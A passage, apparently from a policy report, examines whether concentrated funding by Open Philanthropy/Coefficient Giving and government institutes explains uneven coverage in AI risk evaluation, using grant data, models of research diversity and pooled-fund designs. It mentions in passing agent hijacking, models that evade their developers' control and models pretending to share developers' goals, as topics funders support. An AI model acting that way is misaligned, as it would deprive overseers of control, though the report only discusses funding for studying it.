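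Older research covers groups of software agents, but according to the report, it is unclear how far this applies to agents based on language models. NIST's tests for agent hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of an agent, cover one agent under attack and do not measure how hundreds behave together. Investigations of real incidents, such as the one by METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, can also help, but investigators can study only the failures that somebody notices.

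The missing evaluations would put large numbers of agents, preferably from different developers, into realistic shared tasks and vary the number of agents, their instructions and what they can tell one another. Anyone who expects agents to do much of the economy's work would probably see this risk as neglected relative to its expected harm. The risk would probably also attract more researchers if funding came without conditions, because the scientific questions are new and interesting. It is harder to guess what the public would choose, since most people have never seen a system of many interacting agents.

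### Concentrated power and gradual loss of influence

AI might allow a few companies, officials or governments to control much more than they do now. People might also hand over one decision after another to AI until they can no longer control their own institutions, even if no AI system ever rebels. These are effects on whole societies, so a test of a single model could measure only a small part of either.

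The main counts have almost no categories for these two risks. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* excludes the concentration of authority from its scope. Silva and Oduro divide safety and ethics into 39 topics, none of them devoted to either risk. Their "Participation & Power" group covers community involvement in design, data workers and the Global South. Research on these risks may still exist, but a classification can only count the topics it contains.

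Other fields measure parts of concentrated power. Economists and competition authorities track market shares, and political scientists rate how democratic countries are. The citation counts by Strauss and colleagues measure one small part, the influence of a few companies over AI research. A fuller measure would need to include who controls computing power, how much governments depend on particular suppliers, and whether AI lets leaders do without the officials or soldiers who might refuse an order.

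The experiments on deskilling are relevant to gradual loss of influence because people who can no longer do a task have trouble judging whether an AI system has done it well. Rauh and colleagues also found a few evaluations of harm to human autonomy. To measure this risk, researchers would also need records, over many years, of how often people overrule AI advice and whether their organisations could still work without it. A low rate of overruling could mean that people had given up control or simply that the advice was good.

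The damage from either outcome could be enormous and hard to reverse, so people who think one is likely will consider it badly neglected relative to its expected harm. Those who think both are remote will disagree, and the existing evidence cannot settle the question. An informed public might well choose to spend more on evaluating the risk of concentrated power, a familiar political concern, but it would first need to know what evaluators could usefully do with the money. The lack of agreed measures is a bigger obstacle than the low number of tests.

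### How far premise 3 holds

Every count shows uneven coverage, which could be justified if some risks deserve more weight than others. Giving overwhelming weight to catastrophes would justify much of what appears in system cards, but it would not easily justify having so few papers on interactions among agents or so little peer-reviewed work on dangerous capabilities. If present harms deserve more weight, the lack of coverage of data workers and the scarcity of audits in poorer countries are hard to defend.

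Premise 3 is therefore well supported, though its supporters would disagree about which gaps matter most. The evidence of a gap is strongest for data workers and public systems in poorer countries, where the people affected already exist and basic facts are missing. It is weaker for dependence, which more researchers study than the conference counts suggest, and weakest for jobs, where the experts mostly work outside AI.

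## Does funding explain the gaps

A few linked sources pay for much of AI evaluation, and evaluators measure some risks far more than others. Premise 4 claims that this concentrated funding is part of the reason for the uneven measurement. Several other possible causes would produce a similar pattern even if many unconnected donors paid for the work.

| Explanation | What it predicts | A gap it might explain |
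|---|---|---|
| Cost | Evaluators favour cheap, automated tests whoever pays them | Few long studies of chatbot users |
| Law | Evaluators concentrate on the risks that laws name, once the laws name them | Little work on the loss of skills |
| Researchers' beliefs | Researchers with unrestricted money choose the same risks as everyone else | Few safety papers on relationships with chatbots |
| Publishing | Journals and conferences have different gaps from reports that organisations publish themselves | Few conference papers on dangerous capabilities |
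| Access | Gaps appear where only a developer has the data | Almost nothing on data workers' pay and conditions |
| Concentrated funding | Coverage changes after a main patron changes course, and evaluators with other funders have different gaps | Potentially any of these |

These explanations overlap with funding. A patron can pay for an expensive study, support people who share its beliefs or, if it is a developer, open its records. If nobody runs a study because it costs $300,000, one could blame the price or the funders who declined to pay it.

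### Cost and publishing

The $300,000 figure comes from *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. One interviewee had a complete proposal for a neuroscience study of people using AI but could not run it after losing a major grant. Another put the cost of a computational paper at "less than a thousand dollars". This cost comparison rests on two people's estimates, and some studies of people cost much less than $300,000. The Character.AI survey, for example, paid its participants about $9,000 in total.

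The survey asked researchers to rate, from 0 to 4, how much various barriers had kept them from studying people. Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and trouble finding participants 1.8. Worries about publication and careers averaged only about 1. Funding can save researchers some time by paying for assistants, but it can't shorten a six-month study to six weeks. One interviewee described a colleague who ran large studies of people and wanted to go back to benchmarks, which give a good result within a few months.

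Career pressures were severe for a few people. One doctoral student, whose supervisor cared mainly about benchmarks and more capable AI, was disguising other interests as ordinary AI research. The low average may also understate these pressures, because Bo and colleagues recruited mainly at a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together. Researchers who gave up studying people years ago because no journal in their field would publish the results may not have attended.

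Cost explains the choice of method better than the choice of risk. Automated tests are cheap for bias, hacking and chemistry, which helps to explain why there are so many of them. But funders paid $1.9 million for the Cambridge biology trial while much cheaper surveys of chatbot users remained scarce. Publishing explains even less. It may account for the lack of conference papers on dangerous capabilities, since developers, METR and AISI can put such work on their own websites, but not for the neglect of data workers, whom developers also leave out of their own reports.

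### What the laws name

Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, including those to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is narrower. It covers catastrophic risks, defined as risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with such weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. Illinois's SB 315 also concerns catastrophic risks. Charnock and colleagues quote a provision that requires large developers to explain how they use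 third parties to assess those risks and the measures against them.

Laws that focus on catastrophes leave out the loss of skills, emotional dependence and data workers' conditions, although the European code's broader wording could cover some of them. The laws closely match what evaluators measure most, but they came too late to have started the pattern. Developers and philanthropists already wanted tests for weapons and hacking in 2023, and the EU did not publish its code until July 2025. Legislators probably drew on existing tests and arguments. The laws may well reinforce the pattern from now on, because a developer with a limited budget will first pay for the tests it has to report.

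Manipulation supports the legal explanation better, because the European code lists it and California's statute does not. Founders Pledge made its grant for manipulation tests after the code had listed the risk. The law therefore seems to have influenced the funding, although the donor still chose which legal requirement to help with.

### Beliefs and access

Researchers may neglect some risks because they consider them outside their field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the simple view of AI safety, as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, is in tension with how safety researchers and organisations talk about the field. A researcher who thinks loneliness is somebody else's topic will leave it out of an evaluation regardless of who funds the work.

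Researchers also tend to work with people who share their interests. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. Only 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. The separation is less complete than these figures suggest, since about half of the researchers with at least two papers had used vocabulary from both fields. Beliefs, university departments or grants could each have produced the same pattern.

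Beliefs can themselves depend on earlier funding. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) studies how the AI safety community forms and keeps its shared ideas through career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. It describes an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads books such as *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers in the evenings. By the time such a person applies for a grant, they already share the funder's views. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises the study as finding that close-knit networks and shared jargon give the community influence but also create a risk of monoculture.

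This account fits the evidence from other sciences that patrons shape a field largely by influencing who enters it and who stays. Money for training and careers could explain part of what looks like independent belief. But Ahmed and colleagues describe only one community and have no comparison group. Their imaginary student was already interested in the ethics of technology and looking for like-minded people before joining anything. A real student like this might have reached the same beliefs without a funded programme, or might have gone into research on discrimination if the group on campus had focused on that.

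The survey by Bo and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that beliefs alone explain the gaps. Technical researchers valued studies of people less than social researchers did, but respondents in every discipline judged such studies worthwhile more often than they conducted them. If they skipped these studies only because they saw no value in them, this difference should not exist.

Access to data is the easiest explanation to check, because one can ask who holds the data. Dave and colleagues note that developers can see what users do, the results of internal attacks on their models, and commercial figures. Brundage and colleagues judge that outside evaluators still depend on "company goodwill". Limited access could explain much of the gap on data workers and some of the gap on dependence. It does not explain why audits are scarce in poorer countries, where public bodies often hold the records,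 or why there are few experiments with many interacting agents, which outsiders can run on models they rent.

Better access for evaluators may even widen some gaps. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators begin with how a developer monitors its internal agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether models behave as intended. They have sensible reasons, including recent incidents and the difficulty of studying these things from outside. But an evaluator who followed the list would learn a lot about loss of control and very little about the people who use the product.

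### Open Philanthropy's funding calls

Patrons that changed course should provide the best evidence about premise 4. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, launched a funding call for benchmarks of AI agents. It wanted to know whether agents would soon be able to replace people in large professions, cause massive destruction or greatly speed up AI research. It expected to give each project $300,000 to $3 million.

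Open Philanthropy would not consider tests of fairness, ethics or values under this benchmark call, even for agents. It also excluded tests of whether agents refuse harmful requests, and randomised trials of how AI affects people's work. Researchers could propose such trials, as well as polls and interviews, under a companion call, *Studying and Forecasting the Real-World Impacts of Systems Built from LLMs*, but Open Philanthropy warned that it was more likely to reject those proposals. The companion call closed in May 2024 after $2 million in grants, and the benchmark call closed that July after $25 million.

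The difference is large, but it may partly reflect the number and quality of the proposals for each call, which Open Philanthropy did not report. The companion call was also mainly about AI's capabilities and economic effects, so it was not a call for research on lonely or dependent users.

According to an outside count made in autumn 2024, Open Philanthropy had put 68% of that year's $28 million in public technical AI safety grants into evaluations and benchmarks. Funding for the rest of the category had apparently fallen by about 80% since 2022. A member of the funder's staff agreed that many of the grants had come through the benchmark call, but said that the website did not yet list every grant and that two months of the year remained. The total was therefore too low to compare with earlier years. The staff member also defended the choice of topic, arguing that evidence of what models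 can do might persuade people to invest in safeguards.

The 68% is a rough figure, because the person who made the count classified most grants by title. It implies about $19 million for evaluations, which is less than the benchmark call alone had awarded by July, so either the count missed some of that call's grants or they belonged to another year or programme. If evaluations displaced anything in this budget, it was probably other technical work, such as interpretability. Nothing in the count suggests that the money had previously gone to studies of deskilling or data workers.

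The call led to published work. Open Philanthropy reported in early 2025 that British and American government institutes had used several of the resulting benchmarks, including LAB-Bench (biology research) and Cybench (hacking), to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Those tests took place in late 2024, about a year after the call opened.

But researchers were building such tests before the money arrived. The call cites several existing benchmarks, including a set of METR tasks, as examples of what the funder wanted. *Thoughts on these USD1M and USD500k AI safety grants* points out that at least two grants went to professors who were already developing agents. One was $1,045,620 to Princeton University for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan, whose stated goal was "to build intelligent agents". OpenAI had also released GPT-4 in March 2023,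 which gave researchers another reason to take agents seriously. The money probably expanded this work and sped it up, but there is much weaker evidence that it changed what anyone chose to study.

Open Philanthropy announced two more calls for proposals in early 2025. One, for better capability evaluations, offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million and had stricter topic requirements than the 2023 call. New benchmarks had to test capabilities relevant to a global catastrophe, such as whether agents could automate AI research, undermine human oversight or carry out serious cyberattacks. The parts of the call on the science of evaluation and on access for outside evaluators allowed more general work.

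Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research was much broader. It set aside roughly $40 million over five months for 21 research areas, including interpretability, monitoring and experiments on whether models pretend to share their developers' goals. Grants could pay for anything from computing credits to a new research organisation. The call covered many methods but focused mainly on one risk, that AI systems might pursue goals nobody gave them.

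Open Philanthropy is unusually frank that the areas it lists are "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with", and it did not mean them as a list of the most important ones. A dozen funders would each have such a bias, but their evaluators might not all be familiar with the same areas.

Coefficient Giving seems likely to rely more on its own judgement in future. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance closed in January 2026 with a note that staff would spend more time identifying critical gaps themselves. This could help a neglected risk that has no researchers to apply for money, but it also makes funding depend more on what the staff consider a gap.

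### Two public institutes change their names

Two governments changed the mandates of their AI evaluators in 2025. In the UK, the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February. DSIT (2025), the department responsible, called this a "reset" and noted that it came weeks after a new national plan for AI. The government said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

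It is unclear how much the institute gave up. Peter Kyle, the minister, insisted its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the institute's concerns. A statement to Parliament the same day added that risks may come "from the models themselves" (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025). If Hogarth is right, the institute had little work on bias to give up.

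Nobody appears to have counted the institute's publications by risk before and after the change. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 included findings on people who use chatbots for emotional support, a topic not among Kyle's examples. So the new name did not stop all research on ordinary users, although a narrower mandate may take several years to affect which projects staff propose.

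The American institute followed in June, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presented the new body as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that it would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and investigate foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems.

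The institute was already working on security under its old name. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes the institute's national security testing group, which had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026. The attention to foreign systems is a clearer change. In September 2025 the renamed center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which measured, among other things, how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. Its published work therefore moved toward the new mandate within four months. But DeepSeek had become famous that January, and the institute might have tested the same models under its old mandate.

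Models were also getting better at hacking and biology throughout this period, so evaluators would have moved towards those risks anyway. The announcements are good evidence of what the two governments wanted but weak evidence of what their researchers stopped doing.

### Papers that technology companies fund

A much larger dataset covers AI research in general. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences, with data up to 2022. They used the acknowledgements to identify each paper's funders, which misses gifts that authors forgot to mention and much in-kind support. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10% of the papers, and public or non-profit bodies funded 51%.

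Gnewuch and Ruas compared topics by looking at which fields the papers cited. In company-funded papers, 77% of citations went to the ten most popular fields, compared with 75% in papers with public or non-profit funding and 72% in papers with no funding. They conclude that company-funded research is less diverse. But the differences are small, and the ten fields appear to be the ones that company-funded papers cite most, which would almost guarantee that those papers had the highest percentage.

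The fields, such as linguistics and signal processing, are also too broad to reveal much about risks. A paper on biological weapons and a paper on emotional dependence could be classified under the same field. The data end before most of the AI evaluations in dispute existed.

Papers with different types of funding differed more in citations than in topic. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for those with no funding. If other researchers follow the work that gets noticed, companies could influence a field without funding much of it. But the overall link between type of funding and citations is weak. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133, which means that funding accounts for less than 2% of the variation. They give the share as 13.3%, but the correlation has to be squared to get it.

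Even a strong correlation between funders and topics would not establish the cause. Companies may have drawn researchers to their topics or picked researchers already working on them. Or a breakthrough may have attracted companies and researchers to the same topic. The cause is even harder to identify in philanthropy, because donors and researchers often belong to the same community and have read the same books.

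### Philanthropy as the first to pay

Defenders of concentrated philanthropy can reverse premise 4 and argue that such philanthropy widened coverage when few others would. In 2023 Open Philanthropy wrote that almost no benchmarks measured progress towards extreme capabilities. It had reason to say this about its own call for proposals, but Rauh and colleagues, whose count ended that December, also found few tests of malicious use. A year later, two governments were using benchmarks from the call to test leading models. A committee that represented every view might have spent the money on already respectable subjects.

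Philanthropies still pay for work that governments need but have not provided. Founders Pledge made five grants in the first half of 2026 to strengthen official testing and the institutions that depend on it. It says that the EU AI Office and the British and American institutes need outside help "simply to fulfil their basic mandates". Without such donors, there would probably have been fewer tests for dangerous capabilities, and the other gaps would still exist.

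The reply is largely right about 2023, though others were also starting to pay for tests. Anthropic's policy already listed tests of dangerous capabilities, and the British institute, founded that November, ran its own call for tests of extreme risks. Philanthropy may have brought some tests forward by a year or two, but they might have happened without it.

The reply is less convincing for later grants. By 2025 governments and developers were paying for tests of the same risks, yet Open Philanthropy tied its benchmark funding to catastrophes more closely than before. Its reason was that existing tests were becoming too easy for models. One model had already matched or exceeded human performance in two of LAB-Bench's five categories.

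Concentrated funding probably did not create most of the gaps. It may help keep some of them open, because the largest philanthropy had money to spend and wrote criteria that excluded work on them. This claim is too weak to establish premise 4, and it assumes that good researchers wanted to do the excluded work and that funders with other interests would have paid them.

### A study that could settle it

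None of the cases so far has a proper comparison group. The 2023 benchmark call could provide one, because some applicants won money and others presumably came close. Coefficient Giving would have to share the list of applicants and its staff's assessments of them with researchers in confidence. The researchers would collect everything the applicants published between 2020 and 2027, including reports on their own websites and tests that developers cite in system cards. People who did not know which applicants had won would sort this work by the risk it addresses.

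The comparison group would be the applicants who narrowly missed out. They had wanted to do similar work at the same time, and had seen the same progress in AI. The two groups should follow similar trends in the three years before the call. If the winners were already moving faster towards agents, the funder had selected them for it. Grants were still going out in mid-2024, so effects on publications should mostly appear from 2025. The basic calculation is simple:

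effect of the grant = change among winners − change among near misses

Suppose, with invented numbers, that tests for catastrophic risks rise from 20% to 50% of the winners' work and from 20% to 40% of the near misses' work. The grant then accounts for 10 of the 30 percentage points in the winners' rise. The study would repeat the calculation for each neglected risk, using publication counts as well as shares. If the winners dropped work on chatbot dependence and the near misses did not, the grant drew people away from it. If both groups did as much of it as before, the grant increased work on catastrophic risks without reducing work on chatbot dependence.

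The sample would be small, because $25 million pays for between 8 and 83 projects at $300,000 to $3 million each. The study could therefore miss a modest effect, and adding the 2025 calls would help. Rejected applicants may also have changed their plans to please the funder next time, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. A second comparison group of researchers with similar earlier work who never applied would partly deal with this.

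The collapse of another patron, the FTX Future Fund, can help separate the influence of funding from that of beliefs. The fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gave money to many people and organisations in the AI safety community in 2022. It dissolved that November when the FTX exchange went bankrupt for reasons unrelated to anyone's research. If grantees who lost money moved to different risks while similar people with other funders did not, funding had influenced their choice. Ahmed and colleagues write that the community is "still going strong", which suggests that its beliefs can outlast a patron, but other patrons with similar views were available to replace the fund.

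Both of these designs test the effect of money, but premise 4 is about how concentrated funding is. Testing it would require following evaluators as new funders arrive. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give $250 million in 2026. Researchers could record now which risks each evaluator works on and how many funders it has, then check again in 2028. Premise 4 would have its first direct support if evaluators that gained a second or third large funder had taken up neglected risks and similar evaluators that still relied on one had not.

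## When several funders do better than one

Premise 5 is that the present gaps in AI evaluation are worse than those a wider funding base would leave. Nobody can yet observe what a wider base would do, so the arguments rely on simple models, evidence from older sciences and funders' own experience. History offers examples on both sides. IBM kept working on general speech dictation after DARPA had withdrawn, but the armed services all moved in the same direction on lasers, even though they were rivals. More funders help only if they differ in ways that affect what they fund.

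### Money, judgement and interests

Funders' money is independent if one of them can go bankrupt or lose interest without forcing the others to cut their grants. Their judgement is independent if different people, taking different advice, decide what to support. Their interests are independent if they do not all gain or lose from the same findings. A field's funders can be independent in one of these ways without being independent in the others.

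AI safety may be gaining independent sources of money faster than independent judgement about what to fund. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that its staff advise more than 20 donors who give significant amounts to the field. If one of these donors lost a fortune, the others could keep giving, but a risk that the advisers overlook might get nothing from any of them. The donors can reject the advice, and the staff tailor it to each donor's preferences, so the donors' judgements are not identical.

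Frontier developers have separate revenue and compete over how to build AI, yet they could all lose a great deal if an evaluation persuaded governments to restrict frontier models. Money from outside the industry would avoid this shared interest. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) draws on interviews with 14 specialists about how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control. It concludes that sustained funding from outside the industry would help independent monitoring more than any other structural change. A single philanthropy could provide this funding, but the monitors would then depend on one funder's money and its view of which warning signs matter. The effective number of funders measures only how the money is divided, so it would miss some of these differences between funders.

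### Two risks and ten units of money

A second funder's value depends largely on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a field has ten units of money to divide between two equally serious risks, A and B, and the value of the work on each risk is the square root of the money spent on it. Spending one unit on a risk then produces a value of 1, but spending four produces a value of only 2. Returns are likely to decline in some such way because researchers can do the easiest useful work first. Owen Cotton-Barratt has argued that, over much of a field's growth, each doubling of its resources brings roughly the same benefit, which would make returns fall faster than in this example.

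| | Spent on A | Spent on B | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One funder who judges correctly | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| One funder who overrates A | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| Two funders with opposite errors | 4.5 + 0.5 | 0.5 + 4.5 | 4.47 |
| Two funders with the same error | 4.5 + 4.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 | 4.00 |
| Two funders, only one of them wrong | 4.5 + 2.5 | 0.5 + 2.5 | 4.38 |

No arrangement in the table beats a single funder who judges correctly, so a second funder serves as protection against misjudgment. If each of two funders overrates one risk at random, their errors cancel half the time and the average value is 4.24.

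Adding a second funder to guard against misjudgement is worthwhile only if the overhead is fairly low. Splitting the money 9 to 1 is a serious misjudgement, but it loses only about 11% of the value. If separate offices and duplicated grants used up two of the ten units, even two funders with opposite errors would get 4.00, the same as the single funder who misjudged. A single funder that spent all ten units on A would get 3.16, a loss of 29%. In this example, a second funder adds most when the first would leave a risk with no funding.

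### What models of research can and cannot support

Philosophers have studied a similar problem in how scientists divide their effort. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray images or build models by guesswork. All agree that X-rays are more promising, so all use them, and they never find the answer. In one version of the model, the number of chemists who should use the better method is:

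*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

Here *N* is the number of chemists, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances that each method would succeed with unlimited staff, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. Suppose there are 20 chemists, the chances are 60% and 30%, and *k* is 0.25. The best division is 11 chemists on the better method and 9 on the other, which gives an 83% chance of success. If all 20 used the better method, the chance would be just under 60%.

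Scientists who want credit may divide themselves in roughly this way, because each has less chance of winning it with a crowded method. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that rewarding only the first discoverer helps spread effort efficiently across research programmes. But *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that this defence relies on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate, and that the rule discourages scientists from checking them. In AI evaluation a second test is often valuable. For example, researchers could learn a lot from another trial like the one in Cambridge.

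Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, argue that Kitcher's and Strevens's models suit races towards one narrow goal, such as the structure of DNA. They simulate scientists who explore many approaches to a broader topic, and find that those who avoid approaches others have tried do far better than those who follow others. This model still assumes that the scientists roughly agree on which findings are significant, whereas patrons of AI evaluation often disagree about this.

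These models support varied research, which is different from varied funding. Kitcher defines the best division as the one an all-powerful "philosopher-monarch" would choose, knowing the prospects of every method. A single funder with that knowledge could pay for all the necessary variety. The argument for several funders has to start from the fact that real funders lack that knowledge.

In a typical simulation of how scientists learn from one another, they keep testing whichever treatment looks better and share their results. A run of bad luck can make a good treatment look poor, and if everyone hears about it at once, they may all abandon the treatment and never collect the evidence that would correct them. If fewer of them are in contact, some carry on testing it. Zollman (2025) reviews this work in *Beliefs and Social Networks* and concludes that variety in what scientists test helps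 with difficult problems but matters little with easy ones. Variety also delays agreement, and some ways of preserving it can leave a community polarised.

Research on stomach ulcers is the usual example of how rapid communication can lead scientists to abandon a correct idea. In 1954 a study of tissue from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers stopped looking for a bacterial cause. The study had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later showed that the bacterium causes most ulcers, and won the Nobel Prize in 2005. Later researchers dispute whether rapid communication was to blame, so the case is weak evidence for limiting communication among scientists or funders.

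Funders who share advisers are a little like the closely connected scientists in these simulations, and deciding which AI risks matter is a difficult problem. But the simulated scientists get a result every time they test a treatment. A funder that neglects a possible catastrophe gets no such feedback and could be wrong for decades without finding out.

### The case for one large funder

When one funder dominates a field, it can build expertise. Coefficient Giving has worked on AI safety for about a decade, and government institutes have adopted benchmarks it funded. A new foundation would probably make worse grants at first. One funder can also act quickly, without negotiating with others, and it is less likely to pay for the same work twice.

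A single funder may take more risks than several would. Zollman notes that exploration is a public good, since whoever tries an unpromising option bears the cost while everyone learns from the result. Several funders might each wait for another to try it, whereas a funder responsible for the whole field has more reason to pay for it.

Minimum costs are another reason to concentrate money. Suppose a useful evaluation team needs four units of money, and four funders with 2.5 units each back a different team. They spend all ten units and get no useful team. One funder with ten units could pay for two teams and have two units left. Kitcher reaches a similar result for methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. If developing one method fully would take the whole workforce or more, everyone should use the better method.

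This is a strong argument against many small funders but a weaker one against a few large ones, since two funders with five units each could also pay for two teams. The four small funders could do the same by sharing costs in pairs, much as three funders shared the cost of the biology trial. But sharing costs requires some agreement about what to fund, so small funders may have to give up some independent judgement to pay for anything expensive.

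### One Coefficient Giving or two

The wealth created by AI companies has made this a practical choice for new donors. In July 2026 a philanthropy adviser argued that it would be better for a second organisation to match Coefficient Giving's size than for Coefficient Giving to double. The adviser considers funding too concentrated if nobody could take over as a grantee's main funder when the present one left. This is a better test than counting donors. Epoch AI, for example, would clearly struggle without Coefficient Giving.

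The adviser gives several reasons. One official's decision can determine whether a grantee survives, and some organisations plan their strategy around what Coefficient Giving will think. A scandal or financial collapse at a dominant funder would hurt all its grantees at once. The same staff are also unlikely to be good at assessing both $100,000 grants to new groups and $100 million grants to established ones. Finally, Coefficient Giving, which directed over $1 billion in 2025, might be unable to spend the new money quickly. The adviser expects AI wealth to bring charities $37 billion or more and doubts that a large grant-maker can more than double its giving each year. (The adviser also runs a fund and a consultancy that could benefit if donors looked beyond the largest organisations, and says so.)

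New funders might hire staff away from Coefficient Giving and so could share its blind spots. They could also make harmful grants more likely, because a dangerous project needs only one backer. If each funder independently has a 5% chance of wrongly approving such a project, the chance that it gets money is about 10% with two funders and 54% with 15. For the same reason, having more funders improves the chances of a good project that most of them would wrongly reject. Which effect matters more depends on the project. A survey of chatbot users can do little damage, but a badly handled biology test could reveal dangerous methods.

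The adviser proposes a handful of professional funders who compare notes. That should prevent some bad grants and some duplication, but funders who compare notes closely may come to share the same errors. Exchanging facts about hazards and existing grants would be safer than agreeing on a ranking of risks.

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving called for more funders of AI safety. It acknowledged that philanthropic money for the field was concentrated in itself and Good Ventures, and that other donors could correct the pair's blind spots. For example, it said it had been slow to recognise that progress in AI was making technical safety research more valuable, and was glad that a smaller fund had already been paying for such work. It also said that policy groups often need donors who fit their politics or region, and that many of its leading grantees want only a minority of their money to come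 from any single source.

Coefficient Giving estimated that it could usually offer outside donors opportunities 2–5 times as cost-effective as the last grants Good Ventures was making in the field. One reason is that Good Ventures turns down some grants that Coefficient Giving's staff consider excellent, including some to conservative groups. A donor who relies on this estimate will mostly fill gaps that Coefficient Giving already sees. Coefficient Giving also directs donors to two other funds, whose independent advice is more useful for finding the gaps it doesn't see.

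Premise 5 is plausible for a few large funders with different staff, advisers and sources of wealth. It is much less plausible for many small funders, or for several large ones that recruit from the same circle. Nobody has yet shown that evaluators with more varied funding leave less serious gaps in the risks they measure.

### Who should decide which harms count

Some people would object to a dominant philanthropist even if they always judged correctly. A patron's choices affect which harms regulators can act on, yet the people exposed to those harms did not elect the patron and cannot remove it. How to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against widespread loneliness is also partly a question of values, and wealth gives nobody special authority on those.

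A philanthropist can reply that paying for one test does not stop anyone else from paying for another. That is a good answer from a small donor, but a weaker one from a donor whose departure would close a leading evaluator. Coefficient Giving has faced the charge that its style of giving ignores the American democratic institutions that made the fortunes behind it possible. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told critics something different, according to The Next Web: the organisation does fund work in the United States, and does not fund more because such work is comparatively well served. He was speaking about its giving in general, and his answer explains why the money might do more good elsewhere but not who should decide.

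If AI billionaires set up fifteen foundations instead of one, no single foundation could set the research agenda, but the foundations would be no more accountable to voters. Public money has a better claim to legitimacy, at least where voters can replace the government that spends it.

But governments have interests too. They may want to promote their own AI companies, embarrass a rival country's companies or avoid tests of the systems their own agencies use. Britain's elected government told its institute not to focus on bias, and the people most affected by such a decision may be a minority with little influence over the next election. Governments also answer to their own voters, while people all over the world use the models they test. The legitimacy argument is a good reason to give the public a say in how some of the money is spent, but not to let any government decide alone which harms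 to measure.

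## Designing a wider funding base

Patrons steer evaluators by deciding whom to pay, which topics qualify for funding and who may see a developer's systems. Each arrangement below would take some of those decisions away from patrons. None deals with every kind of influence, so a wider funding base would probably need to combine several.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the questions | What the patron no longer controls |
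|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund with assigned evaluators | Developers | The fund, or the law behind it | Which evaluator tests which developer |
| Public grants | Taxpayers | Officials and expert reviewers | Nothing, but the patron is a public body |
| Regranting | Any donor | Many individuals, each with a budget | Which people and projects get money |
| Partial lottery | Any funder | Applicants, then chance | The final choice among sound proposals |
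| Public priority-setting | Any funder | People exposed to the risk, with experts | The list of topics in a funding call |
| Reserved share | Any funder | Whoever defines "unmeasured" | The option of funding only risks that already have tests |

### The Gujarat experiment

In a pooled fund, developers pay into a common account and the fund picks their evaluators, ideally at random, so developers cannot shop around for a lenient evaluator or drop a strict one. The best evidence for this idea comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

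In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to have an audit every year. Auditors visited in three seasons, measured the plant's emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though a firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

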